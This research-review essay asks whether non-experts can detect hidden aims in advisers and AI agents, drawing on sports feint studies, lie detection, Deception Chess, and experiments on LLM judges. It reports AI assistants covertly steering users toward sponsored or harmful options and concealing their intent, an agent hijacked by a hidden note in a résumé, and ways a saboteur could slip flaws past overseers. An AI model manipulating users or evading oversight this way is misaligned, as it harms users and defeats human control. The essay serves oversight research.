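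Twenty minutes of doing an unfamiliar job helped people about as much as practice at their own job. However, the groups were small, and the test did not measure deceptive kicks separately. In a further experiment, novices watched penalties for about 20 minutes and imagined how it would feel to take or stop them, but they showed no measurable learning.

Experience of the wrong activity may even make people worse at spotting a feigned intention. Cancer, Pirola and colleagues (2024), in *Influence of sport expertise in facilitating and inhibiting the recognition*, tested whether people could tell when a sailor was about to turn the boat and when he was only pretending. Among 87 participants, sailors did best and tennis players did worst, behind people who played no sport. The longer the tennis players had played, the worse they did. The researchers think the tennis players applied movement patterns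 from their own sport. Because participants had chosen their own sports, other differences between the groups may explain the result, but it is still a reason to be cautious about hiring an expert in a neighboring field as an overseer.

### Better eyesight or more suspicion

One study seems to contradict all of this. French boxers, or savateurs, watched a filmed opponent and moved a joystick to dodge attacks, but were supposed to keep still when the opponent only feinted. Experts responded to 47 percent of the feints, intermediates to 30 percent and beginners to 23 percent. The experts may have been easier to fool, but years of fighting may simply have taught them to move whenever in doubt, because dodging a feint is less dangerous than ignoring a real kick.

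Signal detection theory separates these explanations. It treats an observer's answers as the product of sensitivity, or how well the observer can tell honest actions from fakes, and bias, or how readily they give one answer rather than the other. In a study of football, Jackson, Barton and colleagues (2018), *Stepovers and Signal Detection*, the researchers calculated both from the share of honest actions that an observer accepts as genuine, H, and the share of fakes that the observer also accepts, F:

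d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50 percent becomes 0, 84 percent becomes about 1 and 16 percent about −1. Sensitivity is d′, which is zero for an observer who cannot tell the difference. Bias is c, which is negative for a trusting observer and positive for a suspicious one. Here are two invented observers:

| | Honest actions accepted | Fakes accepted | Fakes caught | Sensitivity (d′) | Bias (c) |
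|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting observer | 84% | 50% | 50% | 1 | −0.5 |
| Suspicious observer | 50% | 16% | 84% | 1 | 0.5 |

The suspicious observer catches far more fakes, but only by also rejecting half of all honest actions, and is no better at telling the two apart. If a study counted only the fakes caught, this observer would wrongly appear to be an expert.

Experts still have an advantage under this test. Jackson and colleagues showed 24 top-level and 24 recreational football players an opponent who either took the ball to one side or stepped over it and went the other way. The top players were more sensitive to the difference, even when they could see only the opponent's upper body or only the legs. The recreational players were also more inclined to believe what the opponent seemed to be doing. In Cañal-Bruland and Schmidt's handball study, the goalkeepers were biased toward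 calling throws fake, while the field players and novices were not. The researchers measured sensitivity separately, so this bias doesn't explain why the goalkeepers did better than the novices.

*Knowledge is Power?* reports that knowing an opponent's habits made people worse at detecting deceptive intent, and that this knowledge swayed low-skilled players more than skilled ones. Bayes' rule predicts the second finding, since an observer who learns little from the action itself has to rely more on the prior. An overseer without domain skill is in the same position, and an agent with a long record of good behavior could exploit this reliance.

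### Telling when someone is lying

Liars also feign an intention, since they pretend to be informing the listener. In a 2006 analysis of many earlier experiments, Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo found that people tell lies from truths about 54 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50. Police officers and others with professional experience of liars do no better. Most of the signs people look for, such as nervous movements, have little or no connection with lying. Bond and DePaulo also found that accuracy depends more on who is speaking than on who is judging, a result cited in *It's the deceiver, not the receiver* (Law, Jackson and colleagues, 2018).

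Knowing the situation a speaker is talking about seems to help. In all four experiments in *Listening, Not Watching* (Reinhard, Sporer and colleagues, 2011), judges who were familiar with the situation were better at recognizing both truths and lies than judges who were not. The familiar judges paid more attention to what the speaker said and less to how the speaker looked or moved, and statistical analysis linked this to their higher accuracy.

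This is probably because someone who knows a situation can picture what would have happened and compare that with the story. A person who has often taken a certain night train, for example, will notice if a speaker claims to have eaten in a dining car that the train doesn't have. Nervousness is a much weaker sign of lying, because honest people get nervous too.

Familiarity might help because it gives people facts to check statements against, or because it leads them to listen to the content. *Perceived Familiarity with a Judgmental Situation Improves Lie Detection Ability* (Reinhard, Sporer and Scharmach, 2013) describes an experiment in which three of the researchers tried to change only how familiar judges believed they were with the situation. Judges who thought they knew the situation classified statements 21 percent more accurately than judges who thought they didn't. They were also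 more confident, and their confidence better predicted whether they were right. Part of the improvement again came from listening to the content.

The belief can hardly have given these judges new facts, so it is likely that they all knew enough to evaluate some of what they heard and that those who felt unqualified made less use of it. *Situational Familiarity, Efficacy Expectations, and the Process of Credibility Attribution* (Reinhard, Scharmach and Sporer, 2012) had proposed a mechanism of this kind, in which people use verbal information more when they expect to be able to judge by it. An overseer who assumes they can't evaluate an agent's report may likewise judge it by its tone when they could have checked it for contradictions.

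Long experience doesn't guarantee that people will catch lies. In *The case of Pinocchio* (Reinhard, Dickhaeuser and colleagues, 2011), teachers and trainee teachers judged whether students accused of cheating were lying. The teachers, who presumably knew the situation better, were more inclined to believe the students and caught fewer lies than the trainees. The judges' experience mattered much less than whether the students had been able to prepare, since unprepared lies were easier to catch.

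A judge can also detect a lie with almost no reliance on the speaker's behavior. In *Overlooking the Obvious*, Bond, Howard and colleagues (2013) created an incentive that predicted who would lie, and judges who knew about the incentive and saw the speaker were almost always right. This method takes no skill in the subject of the lie, but it requires knowing what the speaker stands to gain. With an AI agent, that is usually part of what the overseer is trying to find out.

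### From side-steps to long tasks

An AI agent that works for days on a piece of software differs from a rugby player in some ways that help its overseer and in more ways that don't. A rugby defender already knows that the attacker wants to get past and only has to work out which side they will choose, whereas the overseer has to work out whether the agent is an opponent at all. The experiments on movement show who can read an immediate intention, but not whether the same people could infer the goal behind it.

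The agent also has no body, so nothing physical forces its messages to match its purpose. Runeson and Frykholm's actors failed to deceive observers because physics ties the movements of the joints together, and a side-step gives away the runner's real direction because the center of mass has to move with the runner. An agent's actions may still have to leave traces. For example, an agent trying to steal data must at some point send it somewhere. An overseer who knows this can watch the outgoing connections and ignore the agent's explanations, much as the professionals watched the center of mass. But if the agent's goal is only to put a subtle flaw in its program, the trace is the flaw, and recognizing it takes domain skill.

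The overseer has far more time than a defender, which should help. A defender gets a fraction of a second, while an overseer can reread a record of the agent's work, compare it with other records and delay approval. Without the time pressure, an overseer can easily copy the professionals' habit of waiting before committing themselves.

Fakes were also common in these experiments. Jackson and colleagues told their football players that half of the actions would be deceptive, whereas sabotage by an AI agent may be rare. Suppose it occurs in one task out of 100, and the two invented observers from the table judge the agent's work as well as they judge movements. The suspicious observer would raise an alarm on about half of all tasks, and only about one alarm in 60 would be correct, compared with about one in 33 for the trusting observer. A single alarm from either observer would be too unreliable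 to act on, but repeated alarms about the same agent would be stronger evidence if it misbehaved often and the observer's errors were independent.

The research on lies applies most directly to what agents write about their own work. An agent's report has no trembling voice to distract the overseer, but its confident tone or tidy formatting may do so, and these are just as easy to fake. The content is a better guide if the overseer knows enough about the situation to notice what doesn't fit, and the same is true for someone who suspects an expert adviser of a hidden aim. People who couldn't do the work can still have some of that knowledge. For example, a hospital manager who can't read a scan may know that the scanner was out of service on the day the scan was reportedly taken. However, agents can usually prepare what they write, and the students who had time to prepare were the hardest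 to catch.

Feedback may be the hardest thing to reproduce. The badminton novices saw where every shot landed, and a goalkeeper finds out within a second whether a throw was real. An overseer could train this way on tasks whose results are known, and the badminton study suggests honest examples might be enough. But the overseer would have to be sure the examples were honest, and after a real task they may never learn whether the agent they trusted had deceived them.

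## Can a layperson tell whether an expert adviser is on their side?

A layperson can ask an expert adviser questions, compare answers and remember how earlier advice turned out. But the expert can use the same conversations to earn trust.

### Deception Chess

In late 2023, a LessWrong forum user called Zane adapted the chess oracle proposal for human advisers. A weak player faces a computer that would normally beat them. Three stronger players give advice, but two of them secretly want the player to lose. The advisers learn their roles in private and argue in a shared chat, without help from chess programs. The player reads the whole argument and chooses the moves.

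Zane organized two games, each with a three-hour limit. The ratings in the table come from different rating systems, so they can be compared only within a column.

| | Alex's game | Max's game |
|---|---|---|
| Player | About 800 to 900 | New to chess |
| Computer opponent | About 1,200 to 1,300 | Officially 1,400, probably less |
| Advisers | About 1,500 to 1,600 | About 1,900 |
| Result | Won | Lost |
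| Player's verdict on the advisers | 70% sure that a deceiver was honest | Sure of one deceiver, 90% sure of the other |

By the standard rating formula, a player of Alex's strength would score about 9 percent against that opponent, while one of the advisers would score about 85 percent. So Alex had a lot to gain from good advice.

*Deception Chess* (2023), Zane's account of Alex's game, includes comments from the participants. The deceivers, Aphyer and Adam Yedidia, started with good moves to avoid exposing themselves. On move 17, Adam proposed a pawn advance that was Alex's first big mistake. Nobody objected much at the time, but Alex later noted who had suggested it. On move 21, Zane, the honest adviser, wanted an active queen move. Aphyer warned that the queen could get trapped and that Zane was probably plotting against Alex. Aphyer had made up the trap to win Alex's trust, and Alex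 played a quieter move. A chess program later showed that the trap was real, so Aphyer had accidentally saved Alex from what might have been a losing blunder.

Adam was easier to catch. Late in the game he kept recommending a king move that everyone else thought was bad. He said afterward that he couldn't drop it because an honest adviser wouldn't let two people talk him out of a move if he knew they were lying. He also suspected that an early bishop move had given him away, although the program rated it about as good as the move Alex chose.

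The computer then played badly and Alex won. By then Adam had confessed, which left two candidates for the one honest adviser, and Alex put 70 percent on Aphyer. Adam was a stronger player than Alex and about as strong as the other advisers, and he apparently didn't know which of them was his accomplice. After following the same discussion as Alex, he was 90 percent sure that the honest adviser was Zane. This is only one comparison, and Adam had known from the start that he himself was lying.

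Alex won without knowing whom to trust because he judged the moves rather than the advisers. He played only moves that at least one adviser had recommended, avoided positions that looked risky, and took it as a strong sign when all three agreed. He found it much easier to tell whether a suggested move was good than to come up with one. His caution also led him to turn down a sacrifice that Zane believed would win easily.

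Max, the beginner in the other game, had trouble with chess notation and at least once played a different move from the one his advisers had suggested. On move 17, his honest adviser, Conor, urged him to trade queens, but Max followed the deceivers, Blake and Henri. On move 22, Blake told him to capture a rook. Conor insisted that this was a horrible blunder, but time was short and Max took the rook immediately. He lost his queen on the next move and the game 12 moves later.

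Afterward, Max said he was sure that Blake had been lying. He hadn't realized there were two deceivers, but once Zane told him, he correctly named Henri. Max lost but identified the deceivers, which the player who won did not do. But he gave his verdict after seeing whose advice had lost him the queen, and it isn't clear how sure he was before that.

### What the games leave open

Zane never got beyond these two games, which are too few to support a firm conclusion. Aphyer also admitted to playing the deceiver too badly for the game to be much evidence of what a superhuman AI could do. Aphyer had planned to build trust and betray Alex late in the game, but overestimated the computer, which collapsed before the betrayal began.

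LessWrong readers disagreed about whether Max's trouble with notation spoiled his game as a test. One thought it did, because a beginner who keeps misreading the notation would lose even with three honest advisers. Another replied that people who rely on expert advice are often confused about the basics too, and that good advisers should anticipate and prevent such errors. The confusion does make the loss weak evidence about deception, but it is also realistic for an overseer who doesn't know the rules. Zane noticed that the wider skill gap also kept the advisers from discussing more than a move or two ahead with Max. They had to argue from general principles instead, which made it harder for Conor to show why he was right.

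Another reader objected that a player in a long game can see how each adviser's earlier suggestions worked out, which makes deception harder than it would be for a single decision. The reader suggested using single positions in which strong players agree on the best move and weak players can't see it. Someone else pointed out that, with enough time, the advisers could play whole practice games against each other, and the player could copy the winner. A deceiver could win those games only by making good moves. Zane wanted to forbid practice games, because nobody can test a plan for controlling a dangerous AI on a spare world first.

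In *AI debate*, Richard Willis (2023) wrote the arguments of two imaginary AI advisers, one honest and one deceptive, and asked readers to choose a move in single positions. For one position, the readers could only read a finished debate. Three of them, with ratings from about 1,450 to 2,100 on various scales, all chose the deceiver's move. The two moves turned out to be close in strength, so the mistake would have done them little harm. The strongest reader dismissed one of the honest adviser's arguments as nonsense, although it was Willis's sincere opinion. The weakest first sided with the honest adviser but switched after noticing that this adviser had overlooked a good move. An honest adviser can therefore lose a layperson's trust by making a mistake, which a careful layperson may notice.

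In the other position, the reader rated 1,450 questioned both advisers at length. To expose the liar, he pretended that he trusted neither and was choosing between two moves of his own, but both advisers correctly told him that these moves would lead to an equal position. He ended up 75 percent confident in the deceiver. The honest adviser's move would have left him ahead by the equivalent of about two pawns, and the move he chose left him behind by about as much. He had never asked the honest adviser about the two weakest points in the deceiver's case, and under Willis's rules neither adviser could respond to the other without being asked.

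A separate proposal from the LessWrong discussion removes the deception altogether, to find out how well a weak player can rank two advisers who are both far stronger. The player would first play a series of games with advice from one chess engine at a time, to establish how strong they are with each. They would then receive advice from two engines without knowing which is which. If they can tell the engines apart, they should play about as well as they did with the better one alone. The test would have three levels:

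- The player sees only each engine's preferred move and its score.
- The player can also see the continuations each engine expects.
- The player can use the engines in any way, including making them play each other.

The proposer wanted to know whether it is easier to rank engines rated 1,800 and 2,100 or engines rated 2,700 and 3,300, and whether weak players would side with the worse engine because it agrees with them more often. The proposer also roughly estimated how little one can infer about a player's strength from a single move. Chess ratings run from about 800 to 3,500, and a 300-point gap is enough to tell two players apart reasonably well, so there are about ten distinguishable levels. If a game amounts to 30 equally important and independent decisions, a single move distinguishes fewer than two levels (10/√30 ≈ 1.8). But in many positions all strong players would choose the same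 move, which is then no evidence of which of them is better.

This experiment would measure how well people judge ability rather than motives. It would still be useful, since a player who can't tell a strong engine from a stronger one is unlikely to notice when a strong adviser occasionally holds back. The proposer was not planning to run it.

### When the buyer never finds out

Economists call a service a credence good if the buyer can't judge its quality even after receiving it. A patient who recovers after an operation may never learn whether it was necessary, and a driver whose car runs again doesn't know whether the mechanic had to replace the part. Because the seller both diagnoses the problem and sells the solution, they can do too much or too little, or charge for work they didn't do.

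Loukas Balafoutas and colleagues measured fraud by taxi drivers in *What Drives Taxi Drivers?* (2013). Their assistants took 348 taxi rides in Athens, posing as locals, Greeks from out of town or foreigners. Drivers took longer detours with passengers who seemed not to know the city, and manipulated the bill mainly for foreigners, who were also unlikely to know the local fares. How rich the passenger seemed made no difference. The drivers seem to have exploited whatever each passenger appeared not to know.

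In a later experiment by Rudolf Kerschbamer and colleagues, customers brought computers to repair shops in Austria. Each computer had only one fault, a broken memory module. The average bill was about 70 euros, but it rose by more than 80 percent when the customer mentioned that insurance would pay. Most of the difference came from unnecessary parts and inflated working hours.

These experiments measure how often experts exploit customers' ignorance, not how often customers notice. The passengers and customers were working for the researchers, who already knew the shortest route or what was wrong with the computer. The results can help a layperson estimate the risk of being cheated, for example that a repairer who knows the customer is insured is more likely to overcharge, but they don't show whether the layperson could tell an honest repairer from a dishonest one.

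To measure whether clients notice that an adviser isn't on their side, researchers have to know the adviser's real goal and find out what the clients suspected. Knowing the goal is easy when the adviser is an AI system, because the researchers can write its instructions.

### AI assistants with a hidden aim

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book from a large catalog. A fifth of the books, picked at random, were secretly sponsored. With an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books first, 22 percent of people chose one, hardly more than chance. With a chatbot instructed to promote them, 61 percent did. The chatbots ran on five leading models of early 2026, which were about equally persuasive. They seem to have succeeded less by praising the sponsored books than by describing the others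 briefly or with reservations. A reader could hardly notice this without knowing what else could be said about those books.

Afterward, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed any bias. Only 22 percent of those who had used the persuasive chatbot said yes, but most of them could tell what it had been promoting, since 80 percent of the books they named were sponsored. When the researchers told the chatbot to hide its intent, even fewer people noticed, but only 41 percent chose a sponsored book, so concealment reduced the chatbot's influence by about half.

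The persuasive chatbot may have given readers good recommendations even though it was secretly working for someone else. Participants could exchange their book for a dollar, and those who had talked to this chatbot kept theirs about as often as everyone else.

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people imaginary problems, such as which product to buy or how to handle a conflict, each with one good option and three harmful ones. Some of the AI assistants advising them tried to help. Others secretly pushed a harmful option, and some of these had a list of psychological tactics to use. In the financial problems, people switched to a harmful option about 60 percent of the time with a manipulative assistant and roughly a third of the time with a helpful one. Most users of the manipulative assistants still described them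 as helpful.

*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that an attacker had taken over. The 303 participants worked on realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate with help from an AI agent that a hidden note in one résumé had biased. Three quarters felt confident that they could recognize the risks of AI.

| Experiment | What the AI was doing | Share of participants who noticed |
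|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues | Promoting sponsored books | 22.3% |
| | Promoting them and hiding its intent | 14.6% |
| Sabour and colleagues | Steering financial decisions | 13.2% |
| | The same, with a list of tactics | 28.9% |
| | Steering emotional decisions | 8.1% |
| | The same, with a list of tactics | 9.7% |
| Li and colleagues | Deceiving the user after an attack | 8.6% |

The rates are not strictly comparable. Sabour and colleagues counted only people who brought up hidden motives unprompted, so more may have been suspicious. Those who voiced suspicion were mostly right, since nobody suspected the helpful assistant in the financial problems and only 2.5 percent did in the emotional ones. Li and colleagues also report a stricter figure, the 2.7 percent who correctly identified the attack.

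These people had no particular reason to expect deception, whereas Alex knew that two of his three advisers were lying. The low rates therefore show how seldom people become suspicious on their own. An overseer looking for a hidden aim might do better. Detection also depends on how obvious the manipulation is. In a pilot study for *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), people often saw through the manipulative assistant, so the researchers made it subtler for the main experiment.

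In that experiment, 488 people asked the assistant for advice, and half of them saw labels that pointed out its tactics and explained its hidden incentive. People without labels moved an average of 15 points on a 100-point scale toward the belief the assistant was promoting, compared with 3 points for people with labels. The average rating of the assistant's good intentions was 5.0 out of 7 without labels and 3.5 with them. The labels lowered ratings of its ethics more than ratings of its ability, so people seem to have judged the two somewhat separately.

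The labels were accurate because they came from the assistant's own plans. When two of the researchers tried to identify the tactics and incentives in 100 replies from the text alone, they agreed only moderately (0.35 to 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). An AI classifier hardly agreed with them. The researchers had designed the assistant and knew the full list of tactics and incentives, so an ordinary user would presumably find this harder still. Smith and colleagues also asked participants what they thought the assistant was trying to achieve, which is the most direct test of goal attribution, but used the answers only for exploratory analysis.

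### Does knowing the subject help?

None of these experiments compared experts and laypeople as carefully as the sports scientists did, and the evidence is mixed. Li and colleagues found that people with technical expertise were often more susceptible than others. They suggest that these people focused on whether the agent's procedure looked right and trusted its content. A habit of skepticism helped more than expertise did, and people who had it noticed attacks 39.5 percent more often. Most of Salvi and colleagues' participants missed the promotion even though all of them were regular readers, but regular readers can still be unfamiliar with the particular books on offer.

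People who know more about a subject do seem harder to sway. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) reports an exploratory analysis in which people who knew less about investing moved further toward an AI adviser's recommendation than people who knew more. Yet the more knowledgeable people rated the adviser higher on moral trust, so they may have moved less because they had firmer opinions, not because they were more suspicious. An expert can therefore resist bad advice without learning anything about the adviser's motives.

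Novices can also fail to notice when an assistant tells them what they want to hear. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) had novices solve complex problems with a chatbot that endorsed their misconceptions or with one that was much less likely to. The novices got better results with the less agreeable chatbot but typically didn't notice the difference. To recognize that a chatbot was endorsing a misconception, they would have had to know that they were wrong.

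Even people who have been warned dispute an adviser's claims more often than they question its motives. Smith and colleagues classified 1,927 messages from participants who saw the labels. About 28 percent of the messages disputed the assistant's claims, and fewer than 5 percent challenged its intentions.

### Goldman's novice and two experts

The philosopher Alvin Goldman asked in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. The novice can't evaluate most of their claims directly, but Goldman thought the novice could still consider how well each expert answers the other's objections, whether further experts agree, what qualified people think of each expert's competence, what interests or biases each might have, and how often each has been right before.

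Most of these signs reveal competence better than loyalty. A chess rating, for example, shows that an adviser can find a good move, but the deceivers in both of Zane's games were rated about as highly as the honest advisers. Goldman himself was cautious about judging experts by how they argue, since a quick, smooth reply may reflect only skill in debate. Willis's readers had this problem and favored the deceiver after weighing the arguments with some care.

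Agreement among experts helps only if they judge independently. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru says. They would agree whether or not the guru was right, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and their agreement adds no evidence, however many of them there are. In Deception Chess, agreement among all three advisers was useful because one of them had to be honest. Agreement among only two was not useful because the two deceivers could outvote the honest adviser, as they did when Max declined to trade queens.

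An adviser's interests seem more promising, because they bear directly on what the adviser wants, but disclosing them may not change what people choose. In one of Salvi and colleagues' conditions, people knew from the start that the chatbot would promote certain books, and saw the word "Sponsored" next to them. Still, 56 percent chose a sponsored book, not significantly fewer than without the warning. The labels in Smith and colleagues' experiment worked much better, perhaps because they showed where in each reply the assistant was pushing people. In both experiments, the researchers supplied the information about the assistant's interests.

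Goldman placed the most hope in track records. A novice can't check an astronomer's calculations, but can see whether an eclipse happens on the predicted day. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how much judging by track record depends on seeing whether the adviser was right. Participants answered questions about science, logic and probability, each with two possible answers, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. The questions were hard enough that students in a preliminary test got only 47 percent right. In the first four discussions, some assistants always argued for the correct answer and others always for the wrong one.

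When participants learned the correct answer after each discussion, they came to trust the helpful assistant 67 percent of the time and the unhelpful one 21 percent. Without this feedback, they learned nothing useful about the unhelpful assistant from four conversations in which it was always wrong. It persuaded them 48 percent of the time, while the helpful one persuaded them 38 percent. Participants also tended to start with high trust and lose it only when they saw evidence of mistakes, so the helpful assistants mostly kept the trust they started with.

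With feedback, a person could in principle also learn something about the adviser's aim. As in the test for feigned memory loss, getting every answer wrong is suspicious, because an adviser who guessed would get all four wrong only one time in 16. But these questions often mislead people, so an honest adviser with common misconceptions might also get all four wrong. To rule this out, the person would need enough knowledge of the subject to tell which mistakes are common.

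A good record can also help an adviser mislead. In one of the experiments with feedback, an assistant gave each of 24 participants four correct answers and then argued for a false one. It persuaded them significantly more often than chance.

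## How well do language models grade answers to questions they cannot answer?

Someone who can't tell whether an adviser is right might ask another AI system to check the advice. Developers already do this on a large scale, because people are too slow and expensive to read everything a language model writes. An LLM judge is a large language model that grades or classifies another system's output. If its grades were reliable even on questions it couldn't answer, an overseer could use it when neither of them could do the task. The experiments in this section test only whether a judge can tell good work from bad, but an overseer often needs to know whether the work is good before inferring the agent's goal.

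### Checking and solving

Usually, a candidate model answers a fixed list of questions. A judge model then gets a prompt with a question, the candidate's answer and grading instructions, and often writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. In single grading, the judge sees one answer at a time. In pairwise grading, it sees two and picks the better one, usually doing this twice with the order reversed the second time, because judges tend to favor whichever answer comes first. The prompt may also include a reference answer, which is meant to be correct, for comparison.

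There are good reasons to expect checking to be easier than solving. Finding the prime factors of a large number is hard, but anyone with a calculator can multiply them to check. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) adds the example of algorithm design, where running a program to measure its speed takes far less work than inventing it. In both cases, the checker can follow a procedure that settles whether the answer is right without understanding how the solver found it. A judge reading an argument about accounting rules has no such procedure, so it must either follow the argument or work out the answer itself and compare.

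### Grading an exam one would fail

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can be trusted to grade answers to questions they can't answer themselves when they have no answer key. The researchers took 40 math and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an existing test, and added 160 new ones on business and finance. Six models answered all 200, producing 1,200 responses. Three analysts with finance degrees labeled each response correct or incorrect, using answers written by people. The researchers dropped the 13 percent of cases in which the analysts reached no clear verdict.

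Five of the six models also served as judges. All five date from 2024, so they are far behind current models. Because each judge had answered the same questions as a candidate, the researchers could compare its grading on questions it had gotten right with its grading on questions it had gotten wrong. They measured its agreement with the analysts by Cohen's kappa:

κ = 1 − (1 − p_o) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is how often the judge and the analysts agree, and p_e is how often they would agree by chance, given how often each labels an answer "correct." Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. If both label half the answers "correct," a kappa of 0.21 means they agree on about 60 percent of answers, 0.46 means 73 percent, and 0.67 means 84 percent.

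| Judge | Questions it got right: no reference | Questions it got right: human reference | Questions it got wrong: no reference | Questions it got wrong: human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.07 | 0.57 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.59 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.13 | 0.55 |

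Without a reference answer, four of the five judges did much worse on questions they had gotten wrong. The exception, Yi 1.5, agreed little with the analysts on either kind of question. The margins of error are wide (about 0.12 either way for GPT-4o's 0.21), but the pattern is consistent. A reference answer written by a person removed most of the difference. In single grading, the small Qwen 2.5 7B reached an overall kappa of 0.63 with such a reference, while the much stronger GPT-4o reached 0.48 without one.

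The reference has to be correct, but a person doesn't have to write it. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, its own answers worked about as well as human ones once people had verified them. Deliberately wrong references lowered kappa to 0.21, compared with 0.46 for no reference. A judge that writes its own reference is therefore less reliable when its answer is wrong. In pairwise grading, GPT-4o with its own answer as the reference had a kappa of 0.78 on questions it had gotten right and 0.14 on the others. MT-Bench originally came with references written by GPT-4, and Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 they checked were wrong or inconsistent. One of them calculated the area of a triangle as 0 instead of 3 and concluded that there was no triangle.

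Comparing an answer with a reference still takes some ability. Simple programs that picked whichever answer most resembled the reference reached a kappa of at most 0.38 in pairwise grading, while the weakest judge with a human reference reached 0.50. But this ability is much more common than knowledge of the accounting rules. The difficulty for an overseer is getting the reference, since somebody has to be able to do the task or at least confirm that an answer is right.

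### How a good average hides the problem

GPT-4o's overall kappa without a reference was 0.48, which is higher than its kappa on either group of questions. This can happen when one group is harder than the other, as an invented example shows. Suppose candidates answer 80 percent of easy questions and 20 percent of hard ones correctly, and a test has equal numbers of both. A judge that ignores the answers and marks everything correct on easy questions and incorrect on hard ones will agree with the analysts 80 percent of the time. Its overall kappa will be 0.6, but its kappa within each group will be zero because it gives every answer in the group the same mark. A similar effect probably raised GPT-4o's overall kappa, since a judge can often recognize that a question is hard without being able to answer it.

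An average also hides failures when they are concentrated in a small part of a test. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), two newer judges, GLM-5.3 and Claude Haiku 4.5, each graded between 96 and 97 percent of all items correctly, but GLM-5.3 got only 62 percent of the ambiguous items right and Haiku 70 percent. Of GLM-5.3's 121 errors, 106 were on ambiguous items. This test differs from Krumdick and colleagues' experiment because an item can be ambiguous without exceeding a judge's ability. Still, an overseer who consults a judge mainly about cases they can't settle themselves should expect accuracy closer to the lower figures.

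### Are judging and solving the same skill?

Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, doubt that being able to answer a question matters so much for judging answers to it. They tested 11 judges released in 2024 and 2025, including Llama 3.1 405B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Large 2. These judges, too, seemed to do better on questions they could answer. But nearly all of them leaned toward saying "correct." On average, the share of answers they accepted was between 11 and 22 percentage points higher than the share that were right. A judge with this bias looks better when more of the answers are correct, which is usually the case for questions it can answer, because they tend to be easier.

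The researchers therefore calculated how strongly solving a question correlates with judging an answer to it, after adjusting for whether the answer was right. The correlation was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 combinations of judge and test, and never above 0.5. They conclude that the two abilities are largely independent.

This criticism applies less to Krumdick and colleagues, because kappa is zero for a judge that calls everything correct. A low correlation can also accompany a large difference in grading accuracy. Suppose a judge can answer half of the questions on a test, and correctly grades 80 percent of answers to those questions but only 60 percent of answers to the rest. We calculate a correlation of 0.22, which Lin and colleagues would call weak, but an overseer would care about a difference of 20 points.

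They found that a model can answer a question correctly and still grade other answers to it poorly. On MMLU-Pro, a test of college-level knowledge, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Medium 3 scored only around 60 percent when they graded wrong answers to questions they had answered correctly. When judges were given their own answers as a reference, how well they graded was much more closely tied to how well they could answer the questions. On MMLU-Pro, however, this improved the grades only for judges that could answer more than half of the questions.

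In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) directly compared models' ability to answer questions with their ability to grade answers. They had GPT-4o answer difficult questions several times and kept 350 pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. The table shows how often two models from 2024 solved the questions and how often they picked the correct answer from each pair.

| Subject | GPT-4o: solving | GPT-4o: judging | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: solving | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: judging |
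|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 49% | 51% | 61% | 62% |
| Reasoning | 53% | 54% | 62% | 66% |
| Math | 59% | 75% | 61% | 66% |
| Coding | 74% | 60% | 88% | 64% |
| Overall | 55% | 57% | 65% | 64% |

The similar totals make the models look better at judging than they were, because each judge chose between only two answers. Random guessing would pick the right one half the time but would almost never produce a working program. Judging was easier than solving for math, perhaps because a mistake in a calculation is visible on the page, but harder for code. Models that reason at length before answering were much better judges. OpenAI's o3-mini, from January 2025, picked the correct answer in 81 percent of pairs at its highest reasoning setting.

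*Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* (2026) finds that models from several families are often less accurate at checking solutions than at solving the same tasks, including multiple-choice questions and programming. The models accept correct solutions more reliably than they reject incorrect ones, and they miss small errors in solutions that are otherwise right. These missed errors are the most worrying result for an overseer who fears sabotage, because a saboteur would presumably hide one small flaw in sound work.

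A judge can also fail when it has all the information it needs. In *Can LLMs Judge Better Than They Generate?*, Bandyopadhyay (2026) had two models answer questions using only the passages they were given, then judge their own answers. On three of four tests, the models answered more accurately than they judged. The exception was MuSiQue, where questions require combining several facts. Bandyopadhyay also measured attention, the weight a model gives to each part of its input. While judging, the models gave the passage three to five times less attention than while answering, and they gave very little to the answer they were judging. This low attention seems to explain their failures better than a lack of knowledge does.

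Krumdick and colleagues found that judges wrongly accepted their own incorrect answers more often than other models' incorrect answers. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) reports that checking works especially well when the judge and the solver come from different model families, and that mathematical and logical tasks are the easiest to check.

### Errors that look right

Zhou and colleagues studied what makes an answer hard to judge. They had 15 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and several versions of Qwen, Llama and Gemma, solve more than 4,400 problems and judge solutions to them. They measured a problem's difficulty by how often the models solved it. Every problem had a known answer, so they could measure separately how often a judge accepted correct solutions and how often it rejected incorrect ones.

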